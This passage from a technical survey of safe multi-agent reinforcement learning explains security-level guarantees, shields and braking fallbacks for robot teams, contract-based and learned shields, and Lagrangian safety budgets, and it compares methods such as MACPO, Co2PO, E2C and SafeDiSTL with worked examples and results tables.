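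Crandall and Goodrich proved that M-Qubed's long-run average payoff is at least its security level against any opponent. In a stag hunt where a lone stag hunter lost 5, pairs of M-Qubed agents learned to hunt stag, while the other learners tested usually settled on hunting hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-Qubed agents did better with a high discount factor and a low learning rate.

Powers and colleagues reply that the security level is only meant as a minimum. Their agents play a prearranged sequence of actions to identify possible partners, then try to agree on a joint plan that gives each of them at least its security level. An agent turns to its maximin strategy only after classifying all the remaining players as uncooperative. This helps with players who follow the same protocol, but an unknown player who is willing to coordinate may not know the protocol.

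An opponent can also exploit a guarantee it knows about. In the game of chicken, two players each choose to dare or yield. With the payoffs that Powers and colleagues use, if only one player dares, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1, and if both dare, both get nothing. An opponent who knows that the agent will protect its security level of 1 can dare every time and collect 4. Powers and colleagues acknowledge that two algorithms with this kind of guarantee can't be best responses to each other in chicken.

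### Limiting the total cost of learning

An agent whose average payoff is near its security level can still lose heavily early on. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) instead limit how far the agent's expected total payoff can fall below that of a chosen safe strategy. If payoffs in a round differ by at most 1, the shortfall never exceeds 1, however long the game lasts. The agent's regret against the best fixed strategy still grows only with about the square root of the number of rounds, so the agent can profit from a weak opponent.

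The agent mixes the safe strategy with the choices of an ordinary learner whose regret is at most about R:

1. It starts by giving the learner a weight of 1/R, so the learner's mistakes can cost about 1 in total.
2. When the evidence shows that the safe strategy is clearly worse than an alternative, the agent doubles the learner's weight and restarts the learner.

Each doubling also doubles the possible loss, but earlier gains cover all but 1 of it. The agent gains at least 1, 2 and 4 in the first three phases, a total of at least 7, and can lose at most 8 in the fourth.

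The method requires a safe strategy that plays every action with some minimum probability. The maximin strategy in the game with payoffs of 2 and 4 qualifies, but hunting hare and opting out do not, because each is a single action. To keep its loss constant relative to a single safe action, an agent would have to play that action almost all the time, and could miss a better one. Lattimore proved in 2015 that such an agent's worst-case regret must grow in proportion to time. Müller and colleagues suggest learning only among the actions that the safe strategy uses, but if it uses only one, the agent has nothing to learn.

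They used this restriction in tests on Kuhn poker, a three-card version of the game, where the maximin strategy doesn't use every action. Over 1,000 rounds against two flawed opponents, their agent at first won about as much as the maximin strategy, then began to exploit the opponents' mistakes. An ordinary learner eventually won at a similar rate, but lost money first.

Delayed feedback makes this kind of protection harder, because an agent may repeat a bad action many times before it sees the first result. In *Prudent-Banker*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) require stronger evidence before the agent relies more on the learner, and adjust the requirement as the agent observes longer delays. The expected loss relative to the safe strategy then grows only with the logarithm of the total delay. They also prove that no method can improve on their overall trade-off by more than logarithmic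 factors.

*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) requires every strategy the agent plays in a known zero-sum game, including those used only to gather information, to guarantee an expected payoff within a fixed amount of the original safe strategy's guarantee. This prevents a large expected loss in any single game, but small losses can add up. An allowance of 0.01 per game permits an expected loss of 100 over 10,000 games, whereas the method of Müller and colleagues limits the expected total to 1.

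## Shields and backup policies that override unsafe actions

Many robot teams use a shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. A guaranteed payoff protects a robot too little because it only limits an agent's average or total loss over a repeated game, and later rewards can't undo a collision. Shields aim to prevent all harm, whereas a safety budget allows a limited amount.

### Braking as a backup policy

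Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, designed such a component for teams of robots with learned policies. The safe fallback is to brake as hard as possible and then stand still. A team at rest is safe, so the component only has to make sure that the robots can always stop in time. At every step, it does the following:

1. It simulates one step in which all robots follow their learned policies.
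2. From the resulting state, it simulates all robots braking. If every robot would come to rest without hitting anything, the team carries out the learned actions.
3. If some robots would not, it switches those robots to braking for the coming step and simulates again, because a robot that brakes can get in another's way.
4. If the simulation still shows a collision but gives no further robot to switch, the whole team brakes.

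In the paper's example, the middle robot of three is heading for an obstacle. The first simulation shows that it could no longer stop in time, so the shield switches it to braking. In the second simulation, the right-hand robot runs into the middle one, so the right-hand robot has to brake too. In the third, all three robots stop safely, and the left-hand robot continues with its learned policy. A simpler shield that treats the team as one large robot would have stopped all three.

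With ten robots, this search needs at most 11 simulations per step, while trying every combination of braking and non-braking robots could take 1,024. However, the search may stop more robots than necessary.

If the robots start at rest, clear of obstacles and of one another, the team is guaranteed never to have a collision. The shield approves a step only if the whole team could brake safely afterwards, so braking is always a safe option at the next step. This guarantee requires a simulation that matches the robots' real movements exactly, with no randomness, and a central computer that knows every robot's state and policy. Unlike hunting hare in the stag hunt, which brings a reward whatever the partner does, braking depends on the other robots, because a robot that brakes alone can still be hit from behind. The fallback therefore protects a team only if the same shield controls every robot.

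In tests with three or four robots and as many obstacles, Zhang and colleagues trained the policies with MADDPG and a penalty for collisions. Without a shield, a robot in the hardest setting avoided collisions in less than half of its episodes. With the shield, no robot collided in 500 episodes. Three shielded robots reached their goals nearly as often as three unshielded ones. With four robots, the shielded ones reached their goals much less often than the unshielded ones, probably because they had more encounters and had to brake more. The comparison favors the unshielded robots, since they could collide and still reach a goal. The selective shield often got robots to their goals about ten times as frequently as the simpler shield that stops every robot.

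Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the collision penalty to the huge number of situations the network has to handle. Discounting may also contribute, though it does not affect how a shield works. In their simulation, a robot moving at speed 1 must start braking half a unit of distance before an obstacle. If it keeps going, it hits the obstacle 20 steps later, and at the training discount factor of 0.95 the penalty then counts for only 36% of its full size.

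Zhang and colleagues switched on the shield only after these robots had finished learning, so it did not prevent collisions during training. The proof covers any policy, including one that explores at random, but they did not test the method on robots that were still learning.

### Shields that work from the first episode

Most shields for learners come from a calculation made before training. It needs a model of which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are, and a precise safety rule:

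1. Mark every state that breaks the rule as unsafe.
2. Mark a further state as unsafe if every action there could lead to an unsafe state.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.

The shield allows an action only if all its possible results are safe states. The learner can experiment freely with the allowed actions and, if the model is right, will never break the rule, even in its first episode.

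A central shield applies this calculation to joint actions. It blocks as little as possible, but it needs all agents to communicate at every step, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) tried to compute a central shield for a line of three cars, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3% of the work done.

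In 2021, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues introduced the factored shield to reduce this work. As Brorholt and colleagues describe it, each part of the state space has its own shield, which agents join when they enter that part and leave when they exit. This saves work only if few agents are ever in the same part at once. A later version, the dynamic shield, merges the shields of agents that come close to one another. It looks ahead only a fixed number of steps, so it can't rule out later violations.

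### A separate shield for each agent

Agents that can't communicate each need their own shield, and every combination of actions the shields allow must be safe. This can rule out good joint actions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. The only unsafe joint action is for both to choose 1, and the team earns most if Agent 1 chooses 1 and Agent 2 chooses 0. A central shield blocks only the unsafe combination. If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever its partner does, both must choose 0, and the team can never earn its best reward.

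In 2022, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis found a less restrictive way to split a central shield. As Adalat and colleagues describe it, the method starts from one safe joint action and adds actions for each agent as long as every resulting combination stays safe. Suppose it starts with both agents choosing 0, both choosing 1 is unsafe, and the best joint action is for Agent 1 to choose 1 while Agent 2 chooses 0. The best joint action is available if the method first lets Agent 1 choose 1, but not if it first lets Agent 2 choose 1, because it can then no longer let Agent 1 do so. The safety calculation doesn't include rewards, so whether the team keeps its best joint action is a matter of luck.

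### Shields that rely on one another

Brorholt and colleagues design each agent's shield on the assumption that certain other shields work. Their main example is a line of ten cars. The front car drives unpredictably, and each of the nine followers chooses once a second to brake, coast or accelerate. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 meters.

A follower in the middle of the line can't guarantee safety alone, because it can't stop the car behind from hitting it. But the shield of the car behind can guarantee that it won't, so the follower's own shield can assume this. The rear car has no car behind it and needs no such assumption, so the chain of guarantees can start there. All nine followers can use copies of one shield, which took 6.5 seconds to compute. For a smaller version with three cars and a maximum gap of 50 meters, a central shield took 78 minutes to compute, while the separate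 shields took 3 seconds.

The designer must know how the cars can move and must split the safety rule into a suitable promise for each agent. Brorholt and colleagues call finding these promises "an art" and leave automating it to later work. The promises must also be ordered so that each agent relies only on earlier promises.

The same guarantees allowed the cars to be trained one at a time, from front to back. No follower had to allow for a crash from behind, so its experience depended only on the cars ahead, whose policies were already trained. This removes the usual problem of each agent's environment changing while the others learn.

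The cost to minimise was the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds. Shielded cars that drove at random had a cost of 71,871. Training them in sequence reduced it to 26,435, an average gap of about 29 meters, with no violations in testing. The baseline was MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, with no shield but a penalty of 1,600 for every unsafe step. Brorholt and colleagues chose this penalty by doubling it until safety began to get worse. Many MAPPO teams still had costs above 100,000 at the end of training, mostly from penalties. The best team drove very close together, with some crashes, and reached 16,854, well below the shielded cars.

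The fast learning is probably due more to the sequential training than to the shield. A central learner that chose all nine cars' actions under the same shield hardly improved on random driving. A second task was to keep ten linked chemical tanks from overflowing or running dry. The shielded central learner's lowest cost was 292, about the same as the best unshielded MAPPO team's 291, while shielded agents that trained in sequence reached 172.

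### Contracts between agents

Adalat and colleagues removed the need for an order, so that two agents can rely on each other. They call a set of promises, one per agent, a contract. Before training, a program generates many candidate contracts and keeps those that pass two tests:

- If every agent keeps its promise, the team keeps the overall safety rule.
- From the starting state onward, each agent always has at least one allowed action, and any combination of allowed actions leads to a state where this is still true.

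The second test checks all the promises at once, which avoids the circular reasoning that the ordering was meant to prevent. In the game with choices 0 and 1, the contract "Agent 2 always chooses 0" lets Agent 1 choose 1, and the team can earn its best reward.

In one of the six test tasks, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back. If the other two could step off their plates at any moment, the runner's shield would have to keep it out of the doorways, and it could never reach the goal. A contract that forbids them to leave before the runner gets there serves as both a safety rule and a coordination rule, because it lets the runner cross without losing its way back.

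During training, the learner tries the approved contracts in turn and increasingly uses the ones under which the team earns the most reward. It switches only between episodes, so the guarantee covers all of training. The team sometimes earns more under a stricter contract because the agents have less to coordinate.

In three of the six tasks, independent shields could not enforce the chosen rule. In the other three, teams with contracts received higher rewards than teams with independent shields and came close to the rewards of a shielded central learner. Each result comes from three runs of a million steps. The method needs an exact finite model of the task, and the team can reach the best safe policy only if one of the approved contracts permits it. In the task with the largest search, the program checked 12,001 candidate contracts and approved 22.

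### Agents that see only part of the state

The separate shields of Brorholt and colleagues require each agent to observe everything relevant to its own promise. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) covers agents that see only their surroundings and can't communicate. A designer writes a short program specifying which states the team may move to next, possibly in a fixed sequence. The method turns this program into a separate shield for each agent. Each shield tracks all the states the team could be in, given what its agent has seen, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

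Even blind agents can avoid each other this way. If they know where every agent starts, the program can give them a timetable of moves, and each agent only has to count steps to follow it.

The shields need a list of the possible starting states and transitions, and of what each agent would observe in each state. Yang and Yoshida tried two programs, a cautious one that often keeps agents in place and a permissive one that allows as many moves as it can. They tested both on agents that had to reach their own targets on a grid of 16 cells, 9 of them blocked. All agents chose at random among the available actions. The figures are percentages of runs.

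| Agents | Cells visible in each direction | Shield | Collision | No safe action to offer | All reached targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any | none | 72.7 | 0 | 27.3 |
| 2 | 2 | cautious | 0 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 2 | permissive | 0 | 0 | 92.9 |
| 2 | 0 | permissive | 0 | 32.5 | 29.5 |
| 3 | any | none | 96.9 | 0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 2 | permissive | 0 | 2.2 | 53.3 |
| 3 | 1 | permissive | 0 | 41.4 | 25.6 |

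The permissive shield helped even random agents reach their targets, probably because collisions had been ending so many runs. But the less the agents could see, the more often the shield ran out of actions that it could guarantee to be safe. The cautious shield never ran out of such actions, but its agents rarely reached their targets, and training barely helped. In a Q-learning experiment on a smaller grid, agents that learned under the cautious shield did only slightly better than random agents under the same shield.

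Agents can easily satisfy a rule against collisions by standing still. One remedy is to make the rule require progress. In a railway task, Adalat and colleagues used the safety rule that no train ever becomes deadlocked, so a shield that let two trains block each other on a single track would violate it.

### Learning the shield itself

All these shields need someone to supply a model of the task and a safety rule. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had agents learn a shield from experience alone, with a signal whenever a joint action broke the rule. Each agent i has a network that gives each of its actions aᵢ in state s a safety score Fᵢ between 0 and 1, and the shield allows actions that score above 0.5. Training combines the scores into a prediction for the joint action:

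predicted safety = max(D(s, a), min Fᵢ(s, aᵢ))

The minimum is taken over the agents, and D is another network that takes the whole joint action as input. After an unsafe joint action, training pushes the prediction toward 0. Both the minimum and D must then be low, so at least one agent's score must fall, and that agent's shield learns to block its action. After a safe joint action, D alone can make the prediction correct. The agents' shields can therefore block some safe combinations, as separate shields sometimes must. In the game with choices 0 and 1, one agent would learn to avoid 1, while the other could still choose it.

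Melcer and colleagues also scale each agent's scores so that its best action always scores 1, so the shield never blocks every action. This scaling makes sense only if every state has a safe joint action. A car already going too fast to stop has none, so the method doesn't yet suit vehicles with momentum. Every agent must also see the full state.

In ten trials per task, agents took unsafe actions at first, because they could learn the rule only by breaking it, but the number per episode fell to zero during training. In a grid task where each step carried a small penalty and a collision ended the episode, unshielded agents first learned to crash into each other on purpose to stop losing points. The shield soon blocked this, and the shielded team learned to reach its goals sooner than the unshielded agents.

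In *Overcooked*, shielded agents earned almost as much reward as unshielded ones, which kept colliding late into training. Agents trained without a shield but with a large penalty for collisions became "afraid" to move, as Melcer and colleagues put it, and never learned a useful policy.

A shield that changes during training can also destabilize learning. Melcer and colleagues found that after long training, a policy's most likely action was sometimes 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as the next. If the shield then blocked that action, the update was large enough to cause numerical errors. They therefore changed the training so that it stops widening such gaps beyond a ratio of about 500 million.

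### Correcting continuous actions

Blocking works for a short list of actions, but a motor can take any of infinitely many settings. Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, instead moved unsafe joint actions to the nearest safe one. Before training, robots act at random, and a small network for each safety constraint learns from these data how the robots' accelerations affect it. During training, a central safety layer takes the accelerations that the policies propose and finds the joint action a that minimises

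(distance from the proposed joint action)² + ρ × Σ εⱼ

subject to a limit on each constraint j, which the layer may exceed by εⱼ. The allowance matters because several constraints can apply at once, and sometimes no joint action satisfies them all. A layer with strict limits then has no answer. With ρ set high, at 1,000, the soft version gives the same answer as the strict one whenever a safe action exists, and otherwise exceeds the limits by as little as it can.

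Three robots trained for 8,000 episodes in each of ten runs. When they started in safe positions and nothing disturbed them, neither version of the safety layer allowed any violations during training or testing. In an experiment with random disturbances, teams with and without the layer learned at a similar rate and reached similar rewards. The method doesn't need a model of the robots, but it has no protection while it collects data before training, so on real robots some of the collisions would happen then instead of during training.

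Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, avoid solving an optimization problem at every step. A learned policy sets a nearby target for each robot every few steps, and a fixed controller steers toward it. For each pair of robots, the controller keeps the distance at or above

safety radius + d₀ + v²/(2a)

where d₀ is a fixed margin, v is the speed at which the robots approach each other, and a is how hard they can brake together. The last term is their braking distance.

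The controller adds a slack variable μ for each constraint, equal to the room left before the limit. These equations define a surface, and the robot is safe as long as its state and slack variables stay on that surface with μ at or above zero. The controller cancels any drift away from the surface, corrects small errors, and uses only the part of the steering command that runs along the surface. It therefore needs a model of how each robot responds to its controls.

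Guo and colleagues prove that this keeps the robots safe at every step of training and use, under mild assumptions. In simulation, they report almost perfect safety rates, even when policies trained with three robots and three obstacles controlled up to 21 robots. Each robot runs its own controller, but the braking formula is valid only if both robots brake. For example, if the gap between two robots is closing at speed 1 and each can brake at rate 1, their combined braking rate a is 2 and the formula gives a braking distance of 1/4, which is too short if only one of them brakes.

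### When avoiding one robot means hitting another

A controller that handles collision avoidance one pair of robots at a time can fail when three meet. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor et al., 2025) gives an example with air taxis, which can't brake to a halt because they have to keep flying. Three taxis can be in positions where any two could avoid each other if the third were absent, but no combination of maneuvers keeps all three far enough apart. Engineers call such positions "leaky corners". In less dangerous cases, the conflict between avoidance maneuvers leads to gridlock, and none of the robots can get on with its task.

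Finding all leaky corners would require a safety calculation for every possible group of robots, which is far too much computation. Choi and colleagues instead calculate a conflict range, the distance beyond which a robot can stay clear of another robot no matter what that robot does. A robot with at most one other inside this range can avoid a collision if the two cooperate. For their small drones, the conflict range is 1 meter and the minimum safe distance is 0.5 meters.

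The method has three layers. The first is a learned policy that is penalized whenever two or more other agents are inside the range and approaching, so it learns to avoid crowds. If several agents do get close, the second layer picks the one that poses the most urgent danger. The third layer, a safety filter, then makes the smallest change to the robot's action that avoids that agent.

Filtering actions early in training can make agents too conservative to learn the task, so the method leaves the filter off for the first half of training. It then turns the filter on with a safe distance of zero and gradually increases that distance. The method is therefore suited to simulation, where early collisions do no damage.

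The table shows results for air taxis that had to stay 1,500 feet apart. Each figure comes from 25 test episodes. In the first scenario, eight taxis merged into one route, and in the second, 16 flew along two crossing routes. "Too close" is the share of recorded moments at which a pair was less than 1,500 feet apart.

| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: too close | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: too close |
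|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
| Filter only | 618 s | 0.042% | 780 s | 0.129% |
| Filter and crowd penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

Training with the filter alone shortened the flights but more than doubled the violations at the crossing. When the crowd penalty was added, the taxis were fastest in both scenarios and broke the limit least, though at the crossing they were hardly safer than taxis trained with neither. No version eliminated violations, and Choi and colleagues claim a guarantee only for pairs of taxis.

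### Adding or removing a shield after training

A policy trained without a shield may work badly under one. Choi and colleagues flew three real drones through two shared waypoints to their landing spots with a safety filter on. Drones trained with the filter finished in 13 seconds, while those trained without it took 25, because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint while others were passing and that drone had to come back around. In a simulation of the same course, training with the filter raised the average number of waypoints each drone reached from 2.1 to 2.8 out of 3.

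Yang and Yoshida found no such disadvantage on their small grid. Q-learners that trained without a shield and received the permissive one only afterwards reached their targets about as often as those that had trained under it. The results may differ because a permissive shield on a grid seldom interferes with a good route, whereas the drones all had to pass through the same two points. Adding the shield after training did not prevent the collisions during training.

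The opposite change, removing the shield from a policy that trained with one, could be more dangerous. Brorholt et al., Melcer et al., Yang and Yoshida, and Choi et al. all tested such policies with the shield on, so their results don't show how much the policies depended on it.

How an agent behaves once its shield is removed probably depends on how the shield intervened. Some shields remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, so the agent never learns what those actions lead to. Suppose a Q-learner's values start at zero and every step gives a reward of -1. During training, the values of the allowed actions fall below zero, while a blocked action's value stays at zero. Once the shield is removed, the blocked action has the highest value, and the agent takes it at the first opportunity. If the rewards were positive, the blocked action would have the lowest value, and the agent would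 avoid it without having learned that it is dangerous.

Other shields let the agent choose first, then replace an unsafe choice and give the agent a penalty. The penalty teaches the agent to stop proposing such actions, so it should be safer without the shield. However, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues point out that penalties discourage unsafe behavior only as long as the relevant experiences remain in the memory the networks train on.

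Melcer and colleagues add a training term that lowers the policy's probability for each blocked action to that of the least likely allowed action. They did this to keep training stable when the shield changes, but it should also make the agent less likely to take a blocked action if the shield fails. The agent could still take one, and in a state where the policy gives all the allowed actions about the same probability, it would take the blocked action about as often as any of them.

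## Safety budgets during training, and coordination triggered by risk

A shield rules out unsafe actions one by one. A safety budget instead limits how much harm a policy may do on average, and the agents have to learn which actions to avoid. The designer assigns a cost to each unsafe event, such as 1 per collision, and the agents try to

maximize J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

where J_R is the expected total reward in an episode, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the budget. The agents need no model of the environment, only a signal whenever they incur a cost. The protection is weaker than a shield's, however. If the budget is 0.1 collisions per episode, a policy that causes one collision in every tenth episode is within it.

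### A penalty that rises and falls

The most common way to enforce a budget is the Lagrangian method, which turns it into a penalty. The agents train to maximize

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The number λ, called the Lagrangian multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. The learner alternates between improving its policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The price rises when the cost is over budget and falls when it is under, at a speed set by η.

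Suppose a robot team has to choose its speed v. It earns a reward of 20v − v², its collisions cost 5v, and the budget is 25. The best speed within the budget is 5, which earns 75. For a given multiplier, the team's best speed is 10 − 2.5λ. With η = 0.12 and a multiplier that starts at zero, the first five rounds are:

| Round | λ | Speed | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
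| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 44 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 86 | 31.3 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 4.4 | 68 | 21.9 |
| 5 | 1.88 | 5.3 | 78 | 26.6 |

The multiplier λ settles at 2 and the speed at 5, but the team exceeds its budget in three of these five rounds. The method can't avoid this, because λ rises only after the measured cost has exceeded the budget. Starting λ at 3 would make the first round safe, but λ would then fall to 1.5 and the team would exceed the budget in the next round.

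Real learners change their policies gradually and often use a much smaller η, so a violation can last for many updates. With an η of 0.0005, a cost 100 over the budget raises the multiplier by only 0.05 per update.

### Why budgets are harder for teams

For a single agent, theory supports the Lagrangian method: the penalized problem has the same best value as the original one. Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, showed that this can fail for teams. In their example, two agents share these rewards, with a budget of 0.5:

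| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays a | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 1 plays b | 2 | 4, at a cost of 1 |

If λ is below 1, the best joint action is for both agents to play b, which uses twice the safety budget. If λ is above 1, the best joint action is for both to play a, which uses none of the budget but earns only 3. A team that always takes the best joint action for the current λ therefore switches back and forth between the two.

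The best safe policy for agents that choose independently is for each to play b 71% of the time. They then both play b half the time and earn 3.09 on average, but no value of λ makes this their best choice. If they could both see the same coin toss, they could play b together on heads and a together on tails, and earn 3.5 for the same safety cost. A single agent controlling both actions could do this too, so the problem arises only when the agents choose separately.

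Agents that update at the same time can also exceed a safety budget together. Suppose their current policies have a joint safety cost of 0.04 against a budget of 0.1, and each of two agents finds a change that adds 0.05. Either change alone would raise the cost to 0.09, which is within the budget, but both together would raise it to 0.14.

### Methods from 2021 to 2023

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) introduces MACPO, which reduces this risk by updating agents one at a time. Each agent looks for a small change to its policy that raises the reward and keeps the predicted cost within the limit, taking into account the changes its teammates have just made. If no such change exists, the agent takes a step aimed only at lowering the cost.

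*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes MACPO as the first safe multi-agent method that works without a model of the environment. In theory, its policies meet the cost limit after every update. In practice, it can't guarantee this because it predicts costs from samples and approximations, as Zheng, Singh and Mangharam point out in *SafeDiSTL* (2026).

The 2021 work also introduced MAPPO-Lagrangian, which adds the multiplier penalty to MAPPO. It is simpler and usually faster to run, but does not guarantee that agents stay within the limit.

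In 2023, Zhao, Yang and colleagues presented MAFOCOPS in *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*. It updates agents one at a time, as MACPO does, but simplifies the calculation. It computes the ideal new action probabilities directly, then trains the agent's network to match them as closely as possible.

Zhao and colleagues tested all three methods on simulated robots whose limbs were controlled by different agents. All three met their safety limits, and MAFOCOPS performed best overall. On harder tasks with robot hands, MAPPO-Lagrangian took longer to become safe. In one of these tasks, its safety cost and reward both dropped suddenly late in training.

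### Co2PO: warning teammates of danger

These methods respond to violations by making them more expensive, but many accidents in teams happen because agents don't know what their teammates are about to do. Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, added a shared message board to the multiplier penalty. At every step:

1. Each agent uses its own observation to estimate the probability that it will incur a cost in the next few steps.
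2. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the agent writes a message. It contains a summary of the agent's position and state, a list of numbers representing its intentions, a yield flag between 0 and 1, and the estimated probability of danger.
3. Each agent reads up to three current messages, choosing the teammates whose state summaries are most similar to its own.
4. It picks an action based on its observation and those messages.

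The threshold rises when agents write more than 5% of the time and falls when they write less. Agents learn what to send and how to respond during ordinary training, without being programmed to make way for a teammate. The danger estimate is also learned, from the costs that agents went on to incur, so the team has to run into hazards before it can predict them.

Patel and Truong used seven simulated tasks with a safety budget of 25 per episode and trained each method three times for 3 million steps. The table gives averages for the four tasks in which the agents had to make a robot run without incurring safety costs. HAPPO is another version of PPO for teams and, like MAPPO, ignores costs.

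| Method | Best return within budget | Return in first million steps | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 866 | 1,023 | 525 |
| HAPPO | 1,023 | 1,124 | 536 |
| MACPO | 738 | 622 | 6.9 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1,593 | 881 | 1.5 |
| Co2PO | 1,709 | 1,221 | 12.3 |

Co2PO's best return within the budget was about 7% higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's, and its return was also higher early in training. But it exceeded the budget far more during training. Its cost peaked between 126 and 154 in the individual tasks, at least five times the budget, and the paper's summary table gives a higher average of 231. Between 29% and 45% of its test episodes went over budget, compared with none for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Co2PO took 1.6 to 2.8 million steps to comply, more than half of the training run, while MAPPO-Lagrangian complied from the first test at 16,000 steps.

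These figures come from tests without exploration, so the costs of exploratory actions would come on top.

Patel and Truong describe the early violations as deliberate. They designed Co2PO to produce safe final policies, and acknowledge that its violations during training may be unacceptable in some real systems. Co2PO's faster start may also be due to the learning rate, which they set more than five times as high for its policy networks as for MAPPO-Lagrangian's.

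Removing parts of the method shows more clearly what the messages contributed. The table lists the best return within the budget on two of the running tasks.

| Version | Two-agent cheetah | Four-agent ant |
|---|---|---|
| Full Co2PO | 2,054 | 1,468 |
| No message board | 1,907 | 1,365 |
| Agents write at every step | 1,915 | 1,284 |
| No training of the danger estimate | 1,936 | 566 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian, for comparison | 1,904 | 1,374 |

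Without the board, Co2PO did about as well as MAPPO-Lagrangian, so the messages account for its higher return. That advantage also disappeared when agents wrote to the board all the time. Leaving the danger estimate untrained hurt performance most. The ant's return fell by more than half, and its final cost rose from 11.3 to 28.2, above the budget. In a separate test across the four running tasks, predicting danger eight steps ahead rather than only at the current step cut the final cost from 19.3 to 9.4.

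The running tasks are an odd test of yielding, however, because the agents control different joints of the same robot. The other three tasks are a better test because separate robots move around a shared space. In the easiest of these, no method incurred any cost, and HAPPO earned the highest reward. In the other two, every method exceeded the cost limit in every test episode. On one of them, Co2PO ended with a cost of 79, compared with 56 for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 47 for HAPPO. The experiments therefore don't show that robots trained with Co2PO can learn to make way for one another within a safety budget.

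### E2C: a budget for the whole team

Penalties for unsafe events can discourage agents from learning to cooperate. In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) studied rovers that earn a reward only if three or four of them observe the same point at once. The rovers have to gather to earn it, which causes collisions. Early in training, they collide but don't yet earn the reward, so the easiest way to reduce the penalty is to keep apart or stop moving.

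Earlier methods usually gave each agent its own budget and multiplier, which can restrict the team unnecessarily. Suppose five rovers may have 20 collisions in total. With individual budgets of 4, a rover that enters a crowded area can use up its allowance while its teammates have most of theirs left. With a shared budget of 20, the team can use its allowance where it is most useful. If the team's cost is the sum of the individual costs, the shared budget allows every joint policy that the individual budgets allow, as well as others.

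The shared version uses a single multiplier and a network that estimates costs from all the agents' observations and actions. These estimates are usually better than those based on one agent's observations, but they become harder to learn as the team grows.

E2C, by Aydeniz and colleagues, also rewards agents for new observations. In the rover tasks, the bonus is 1 divided by the number of times the agent has had a similar observation in that episode, so the tenth gets a bonus of 0.1. In tasks with more detailed observations, the bonus is log(D + 1), where D is the distance from the new observation to one of its nearest neighbors among earlier observations.

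The usual alternative is to reward agents for choosing actions more randomly. Random moves near teammates cause collisions, whereas a robot can reach new places by moving deliberately. In one test with a very strict limit, agents rewarded for random actions couldn't meet the limit. Their multipliers kept growing, and they performed worst of all.

In the rover tasks, E2C earned about as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO and incurred about half the cost. The paper's claim that E2C reduces unsafe behavior by up to 50% comes from this comparison, in which the MAPPO agents had no reason to avoid collisions. In the test with the strict limit, constrained MAPPO without an exploration bonus had slightly lower costs than E2C but performed much worse on the task.

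The shared budget helped most in the largest rover teams. In three games with an opponent, the results were less consistent:

- In a game where the team had to reach a landmark while misleading an opponent, E2C with a shared budget learned in about half as many steps as the constrained methods without the bonus for new observations.
- In the other two games, agents without that bonus often learned to stand still, while E2C agents learned to do the task with few collisions. It made little difference whether they had a shared budget or individual ones.

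### Deciding which agent caused a violation

With a shared budget, every agent receives the same penalty whoever caused the violation. If three robots carry a load and one has to steer it around an obstacle, a penalty for all three also discourages the two that were moving it toward the goal. SafeDiSTL divides the penalty according to each agent's influence:

1. It records the worst violation so far in the episode and adds a cost only when a worse one occurs. For violations of 0, 2, 1, 5 and 3, the added costs are 0, 2, 0, 3 and 0.
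2. It calculates how strongly a small change in each agent's action would have affected the safety of the whole episode.
3. It splits each added cost among the agents in proportion to their influence at that step.

The team's total cost doesn't change, and the multiplier still depends on that total.

Zheng and colleagues used SafeDiSTL to train three simulated robots to push a load past obstacles. With one obstacle, the robots delivered the load without touching the obstacle in 35.6% of tests, compared with 7% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and none for MACPO. With three obstacles, the success rate was 3.5%, compared with 2.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. In a traffic task, SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO, while MAPPO-Lagrangian and MACPO each completed less than half as many as unconstrained MAPPO. All three constrained methods almost eliminated overloading of the central area.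 These results are for finished policies and don't measure how often the agents broke the limits while learning.

The second step needs a simulator that can calculate the effects of small changes in actions, which is difficult when robots touch one another. This step also measures only how much influence an agent had, not whether it was good or bad. A robot that steered the load away from the obstacle can therefore receive as much of the penalty as one that pushed the load toward it.

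### How discounting hides late violations

Many papers define the cost in the same way as the discounted return:

J_C = E[Σ γᵗcₜ]

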